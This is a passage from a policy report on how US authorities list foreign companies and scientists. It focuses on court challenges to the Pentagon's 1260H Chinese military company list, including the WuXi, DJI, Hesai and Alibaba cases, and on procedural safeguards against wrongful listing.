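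The NSF case mixes the two effects because the database appeared during a freeze on grant reviews. The database's cut-off date might help to separate them. The committee covered only grants from the Biden years, so a scientist who won a grant in December 2020 would not be listed, even if her abstract used the same words as one from February 2021. She would still have faced the same freeze and presidential order as the scientist who was listed.

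Suppose that 20% of the scientists with the earlier grants removed diversity-related language from their next proposal, and 35% of those with the later grants did. The difference of 15 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the effect of being named. The earlier grants should contain the same words as the later ones. Otherwise the listed scientists would seem to cut back more simply because they had used more of those words. The comparison should also leave out anyone whose grant NSF cancelled, so that the effect of losing money is not counted as an effect of the list.

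In the visa case, most of the people who reported changing their work were not on the list. They feared losing the right to live in the United States or return to it, which is a heavier penalty than losing a grant. American citizens in the coalition did not face that risk. If they had also taken their names off its reports after December 2025, stigma would be a likely reason, but if only foreign members had done so, that would suggest the threat of exclusion was the reason. The coalition says its American members have suffered too, mainly because foreign colleagues withdrew from shared projects.

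Because the policy has been suspended, the coalition could also test whether it had kept foreign members away, by comparing how many signed coalition reports and attended events before December 2025, between then and July 2026, and after the ruling. Member A expected to be much more likely to work publicly with the coalition again if the policy ended. A clear recovery in the numbers would suggest that the policy had kept members away. If the numbers stayed low, the result would be harder to interpret, because a higher court could still revive the policy and Boasberg's order does not rule out other kinds of retaliation.

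## What evidence courts required for the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Three weeks after he suspended the visa policy, Chief Judge Boasberg ruled on a much longer list, the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies. Several companies have sued to be removed, and their cases show how much evidence an American authority needs before it can publish a name. None of the cases concerns AI safety, though one of the companies is Alibaba, which develops Qwen. The others make phones, drones or car sensors, or help develop drugs.

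### The legal test and the consequences of a listing

Section 1260H requires the defence secretary to identify every Chinese military company operating directly or indirectly in the United States. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains that a company can qualify in two ways. One is a tie to the Chinese armed forces, the security services or certain government bodies, including the industry ministry, the commission that manages state-owned companies (SASAC) and the agency that coordinates weapons research (SASTIND). The tie can be ownership, control, acting as an agent or, since December 2024, affiliation, which Congress defined as "close formal or informal association".

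The other way is to be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. A company can qualify as a contributor by knowingly accepting government help through science programmes that military planners started. Neither definition requires a company to have made a weapon or sold anything to the army.

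The Pentagon named 20 companies under an earlier statute and 188 after its June 2026 update, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist*. The penalties have also grown. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts with listed companies, and a year later the ban will extend to buying their goods and services through contractors.

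The list now also affects research funding. Under a March rule described by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the Pentagon's ban on funding joint fundamental research applies to companies on this list as well as universities on the section 1286 list. An American professor therefore could not use a Pentagon grant to study language models with Alibaba's engineers. The ban also covers using a listed company's equipment, and it is unclear whether a downloaded Qwen model would count as equipment.

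### How a company learns of its listing

Section 1260H does not require the Pentagon to warn a company or hear its side before listing it. The Pentagon must publish the list every year until the end of 2030, and since December 2024 it has had to include a justification for each company. The deputy defence secretary made the determinations in the latest update, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026).

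WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that researches and manufactures drugs for other firms, tried to make its case in advance by briefing Pentagon officials in August 2024 and answering their written questions. The January 2025 list did not include it. After Congress widened the definitions, the company asked for another meeting and got one in November 2025. It did not know that the deputy secretary had told Congress in October that the company belonged on the list.

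In February 2026 the Pentagon released a list naming WuXi and withdrew it about an hour later. WuXi requested the reasoning under the Freedom of Information Act but got no answer in time. On 8 June it wrote to the deputy secretary to dispute the February justification, and hours later the Pentagon listed it with the same one-sentence justification. WuXi first saw excerpts of the internal report behind that sentence after it sued. The company had spoken to officials for nearly two years without getting a chance to correct the evidence they used.

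A listed company can ask the Pentagon to take it off the list or go to court, and the drone maker DJI did both. The Pentagon listed DJI in October 2022 without warning, refused its petition for removal and listed it again in January 2024.

### Facts that were sufficient and facts that were too thin

Courts review a listing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on decisions by federal agencies. They ask whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", and whether substantial evidence supported the findings behind it. Despite its name, substantial evidence is a low standard. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) describes it as evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate". A judge who would have reached a different conclusion must still uphold a finding that meets this standard.

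The Pentagon met the standard of evidence on one point against DJI. Its report said DJI was receiving government help because a Chinese planning agency with military connections had recognised the company as a National Enterprise Technology Center. The Pentagon relied on a news article describing the subsidies, tax breaks and state investment such centres receive. DJI's lawyers replied that the article showed only that the company was eligible for these benefits, and that it had never received any through the programme. The appeals court thought it reasonable to infer that DJI took the benefits, partly because the article described many other subsidies DJI had sought and received.

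The Pentagon's evidence against WuXi did not meet the standard. The Pentagon wrote that a fund belonging to a state-owned aviation company held 5.32% of WuXi, but the fund had invested 5.32% of its money in WuXi shares. WuXi calculated that those shares were worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company, and that a 5.32% stake would have cost around $850 million, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. Boasberg called the Pentagon's conclusion "flat-out wrong" and blocked the listing on 7 August 2026.

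The court let the Pentagon draw a debatable conclusion from its source on DJI, but in WuXi's case the Pentagon misreported its source. A company therefore has a much better chance in court if it can point to a factual mistake than if it can offer a more convincing interpretation of the same facts.

The evidence against the phone maker Xiaomi was accurate but had little to do with the military. The Pentagon listed the company in January 2021 under the earlier statute, which meant Americans would be banned from investing in it. According to ECNS's *Court blocks Trump ban on phone maker* (2021), the Pentagon relied on an award Xiaomi's founder had received for service to the country and on the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the heads of chilli sauce and infant formula companies. He also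 noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics.

Judge Contreras blocked Xiaomi's listing in March 2021. The Verge's *Judge blocks US restrictions against Chinese smartphone maker Xiaomi* quotes him as "somewhat skeptical" that important security interests were at stake. In May, *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (Contreras, 2021) blocked Luokung's listing too. He did not accept investment in AI as proof of military ties, which is somewhat reassuring for civilian AI companies. But Congress has since added broader grounds for listing, such as affiliation, so evidence that failed against Xiaomi might succeed today if the Pentagon combined it with other evidence.

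### Joint research as evidence of military ties

The Pentagon's other claims about WuXi involved activity closer to academic collaboration. It said WuXi was affiliated with SASTIND because the company had conducted studies "in partnership with" five universities that SASTIND supervises, including Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong. It cited one study at a military hospital as evidence that WuXi was affiliated with the army.

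All of these claims came from a table of Chinese government approvals for drug studies. The table listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as third-party laboratories. Other organisations, mostly large drug companies, had applied for the approvals, including the Danish company Novo Nordisk for the study at the military hospital. Boasberg wrote that the Pentagon's logic would make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company, because it had applied for approval of another study at a hospital affiliated with Peking University.

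Boasberg left open whether a laboratory's role might be a close enough tie to show affiliation if the Pentagon described it accurately and explained why it mattered. A Chinese AI company that actually tested its models' safety with Shanghai Jiao Tong could therefore give the Pentagon evidence for listing it. This is an inference from a drug-industry case, but the risk would give such a company a reason to avoid openly published joint work, which is the easiest kind for officials to find.

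### Prior notice and the Hesai ruling

Hesai makes lidar sensors, which measure distance with light and help cars drive themselves. The Pentagon listed the company in January 2024, then replaced that listing in October with one based on additional reasons. Judge Paul Friedman upheld the new listing in July 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that he found only one of three pieces of evidence about lidar's military uses helpful. That evidence was an online article that described those uses and suggested a link between Hesai and a company founded to supply electronics to the Chinese military.

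The two sides also disagreed about how close a tie the law requires. Hesai argued that the industry ministry would need effective control over the company. The Pentagon replied that if Congress had meant this, "it would simply have said as much", according to Trade Law Daily's *DOD Backs Designation of Lidar Firm as Chinese Military Company* (2025).

The D.C. Circuit reversed Friedman's judgment on 18 August 2026 without deciding whether the evidence was good enough. Judge Garcia (2026) explains in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon violated Hesai's right to due process by making its final decision without first showing the company the unclassified evidence and letting it respond. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger this right, but Hesai had also lost the legal right to compete for some government contracts, and it did not need to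 name a specific contract it wanted.

DJI had lost a due process claim in the same court four days earlier because its lawyers argued that the label had largely shut the company out of its business. That was hard to defend when DJI held about 90% of the world's consumer drone market. Its lawyers did not properly raise the argument about government contracts, so the court did not consider it.

Hesai stayed on the list after winning its case. The court ruled that the Pentagon should have heard the company before listing it, but left the 2024 listing in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. By the time of the ruling, Hesai had been on the list for two and a half years, and the Pentagon had already listed it again in June 2026.

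### Alibaba remained on the list

The Pentagon added Alibaba to the list on 8 June 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, officials found that Alibaba was affiliated with the industry ministry and "indirectly affiliated with" SASAC. Alibaba sued in California on 23 June, arguing that the listing violated the Administrative Procedure Act and the company's rights to free speech and due process.

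Alibaba also challenged a related law that bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies whose lobbyists represent a listed firm. All of Alibaba's registered lobbyists, more than two dozen, withdrew in the weeks around 30 June, when the law took effect. The law made lobbying firms choose between Alibaba and clients with Pentagon contracts, so withdrawing was not over-compliance. The withdrawals also deprived Alibaba of help in arguing its case to Congress and federal agencies.

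On 26 October Judge Eumi Lee blocked the lobbying restriction as it applied to Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* states that the injunction leaves the listing in place, and The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting* confirms that Lee did not rule on it. On 1 December Lau and colleagues still described Alibaba as listed. Some reports, including one in Global Times, mentioned a victory over "certain Pentagon restrictions", which could suggest that Alibaba had been removed from the list.

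Boasberg's opinion may support Alibaba's main claim. He doubted that the statute covers "indirect" affiliation, since the word "indirectly" seems to apply only to ownership and control. But he did not decide the question, his opinion does not bind a court in California, and the Pentagon also alleges that Alibaba is directly affiliated with the industry ministry.

| Company | Main evidence | Ruling | Result |
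|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Founder's award; investment in 5G and AI | Listing blocked, March 2021 | Investment ban did not take effect as planned |
| WuXi AppTec | Misread fund holding; laboratory work | Listing blocked, 7 August 2026 | Removed in November; Pentagon may relist it |
| DJI | State benefits; a classified finding | Partly upheld, partly sent back, 14 August 2026 | Still listed |
| Hesai | Military uses of lidar; alleged state ties | Procedure violated due process, 18 August 2026 | Still listed |
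| Alibaba | Alleged affiliation with state bodies | Lobbying restriction blocked, 26 October 2026 | Still listed |

### What judges cannot correct

Judges are especially reluctant to overrule the Pentagon on national security. They accept its assessment of how dangerous China's military-civil fusion policy is and how much a company's ties to the state matter. Boasberg could intervene because checking whether the Pentagon had read a fund report correctly required no military expertise. He could not decide for himself whether WuXi was a threat, and he left the Pentagon free to list the company again with accurate evidence and a better explanation.

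The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November, more than three months after the injunction. The removal was "without prejudice" to relisting the company on other grounds, according to the official notice quoted in Global Times' *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*.

Classified evidence makes mistakes harder to find. The Pentagon's report on DJI had a section on how the company contributes to China's defence industry, but officials had blacked out everything except the heading. Judge Friedman upheld the finding without reading the classified text, relying on the government's court filings and other parts of the report. The appeals court sent the question back to him because a judge may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. Friedman can now read the classified section privately, and he may decide whether DJI's lawyers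 can see any of it.

WuXi found the 5.32% mistake because the Pentagon's sources were public. If that claim had been in a classified section, the company could not have explained the mistake, and a judge would have had to notice it without the company's help. The government did not claim to have secret evidence against WuXi, which made the case unusually easy to review.

A company also can't win by showing that the Pentagon left out similar firms. DJI argued that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same Chinese technology-centre status and made products with military uses. The court replied that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every comparable company before listing one. The article on DJI counted 1,636 of these centres, so the Pentagon has much freedom in choosing which to investigate.

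Because the list is annual, a company can be listed again before judges finish reviewing its earlier listing. In August 2026, judges were still reviewing DJI's January 2025 listing, although the Pentagon had already listed the company again, giving new reasons. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* notes that even a complete victory over the old listing would not remove the new one.

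### Customers who left early

WuXi's case contains some of the best evidence of how a 1260H listing affects lawful business. Customers were asking about the listing within ten days of its publication. One American drug company then paused all dealings with WuXi, another put its joint projects on hold, and two others ended or redirected programmes to protect their government funding. A supplier stopped shipments.

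The BIOSECURE Act, a 2025 law restricting federal money for work with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, did not yet prohibit any of these dealings. It might never have applied to WuXi, because the White House budget office still had to draw up a separate list. Boasberg nevertheless thought the customers were acting rationally, since moving a drug programme takes years and many of them depend on federal contracts or grants.

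Most of these facts come from WuXi's chief executive and an expert it hired, so they probably describe the worst cases. Other figures suggest a smaller overall effect. Mint's *What is WuXi AppTec?* reports that the company's Hong Kong shares rose nearly 80% from their early-June low and that it raised its growth forecast. DJI remained the world's leading drone maker after years on the list, perhaps because hobbyists don't worry about losing federal grants. Many university laboratories need those grants, so they resemble WuXi's customers more than DJI's.

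### Officials' objections to prior notice

The government told the D.C. Circuit that a warning would let companies hide their ties by moving assets into new firms or concealing who owned them. The court said officials must explain why a warning would cause a problem in the particular case, but it did not reject the argument in general. Officials had not given that explanation for Hesai, which has publicly traded shares and already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. The argument would be stronger for a small private company that could transfer its business to a new firm in a week.

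The need for speed can also justify acting before giving notice. Courts have allowed officials to seize a yacht without warning its owner, who could otherwise sail it away. A company can't escape the 1260H list that way, because officials can still list it after reading its reply. The Pentagon also took eight months to publish WuXi's listing after announcing its view to Congress, which was long enough to send the company the evidence and consider its answer.

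The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some evidence from a company than to list the company without warning. The appeals court required the Pentagon to share only unclassified material, so officials can still protect their informants and surveillance methods. But this limit gives officials an incentive to rely on classified evidence even when they also have public sources, because the company can't see or rebut it.

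### Testing the safeguards

Reformers could ask for seven safeguards: prior notice, public reasons, a defined standard of evidence, independent review, periodic expiry, a removal process and correction of errors. The 1260H list already has weak versions of most of them.

| Safeguard | Present position | Likely effect on lawful research |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | Due process can require it, as in Hesai's case | Fewer wrongful listings, but a leak could start the stigma early |
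| Public reasons | Required, but may be one sentence | Partners could judge whether the concern affects their project |
| Evidence standard | Substantial evidence | A higher standard would make the label more reliable |
| Independent review | Federal courts, after listing | Helps companies that can afford to sue and wait |
| Periodic expiry | New list every year, often with the same names | Would limit lasting stigma if each renewal needed fresh evidence |
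| Removal route | Annual revision and informal requests | A deadline would shorten the period of doubt |
| Correction of errors | Pentagon can remove a name without admitting a mistake | An explanation could bring some partners back |

The BIOSECURE Act has a more developed procedure. When the White House budget office names a company under its own criteria, it must give the company written notice of those criteria and, as far as security allows, the information behind the decision, according to Mondaq's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Provisions And New Opportunities For Biotech*. The company then has 90 days to object. A listed company can also ask for removal, and the office must answer within 90 days. But the Act does not provide this advance notice to companies it covers because they are on the 1260H list.

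The EU's Court of Justice set similar requirements in two rulings on Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a United Nations list of people associated with al-Qaeda. In 2008 it annulled the EU's freeze on his assets because the EU had not told him the evidence against him or let him respond. The court left the freeze in force for up to three months so the EU could correct its procedure, much as the D.C. Circuit did with Hesai. The EU then gave Kadi a summary of reasons and listed him again. In 2013 the court ruled for him again because some of the allegations were too vague to check and the EU had produced no evidence for the others.

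In the 2013 Kadi ruling, the judges went further than in the Hesai ruling by examining whether the allegations had a solid factual basis. If the authorities refuse to show the court their secret evidence, the court must decide without it. Even so, it took Kadi nearly five years after his first victory to win the second.

These procedures reduce stigma mainly by making mistakes less common, but they also depend on a clear correction when a mistake occurs. The notice of WuXi's removal cited the court order and did not mention that the Pentagon had misread its sources, so a compliance officer who saw only the notice could reasonably think WuXi was removed on a technicality. A sentence withdrawing the 5.32% claim would have been more useful to WuXi's partners.

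Fair procedure would probably do little to reduce retaliation, because bodies such as the China Computer Federation object to political exclusions regardless of the evidence. The Center for Data Innovation's proposed amendments to the extraction bill, apart from the safe harbours, would probably also do little, because they deal with who should be on the list.

### Lawful dealings with a correctly listed company

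Better evidence also does little to help researchers who want to work with a company that belongs on the list. If, hypothetically, 20 of the 188 listings were mistakes and each listed company had ten lawful research partnerships in the United States, correcting every mistake would take the companies in 200 partnerships off the list. The other 1,680 partnerships would still involve a listed company, and the researchers in them would know no more about what they could do.

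A university deciding whether to work with Alibaba needs to know that its staff may still download Qwen and write papers with Alibaba's engineers if they don't use Pentagon money. It also needs to know whether running Qwen on a Pentagon grant counts as using Alibaba's equipment. The Pentagon's one-sentence justifications include none of this, only the reason a company is on the list.

The Pentagon could publish a short statement with every list, explaining which dealings the law restricts, when the restrictions start, and which common research activities remain lawful. This would not reveal secret evidence or help companies hide their ties. It would mainly reduce uncertainty and over-compliance, as the 2019 clarification for Huawei's reviewers did.

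It would not persuade everyone to stay. The two customers who dropped WuXi to protect their funding were preparing for restrictions that might come later, and lawyers encourage this kind of planning. Even after WuXi won its injunction, the National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* advised organisations to consider acting ahead of the law's timetable. A university that expects Congress to extend the research ban to other federal grants could drop Alibaba for the same reason. To change its mind, officials would have to promise that any new restriction would exempt projects already under way.
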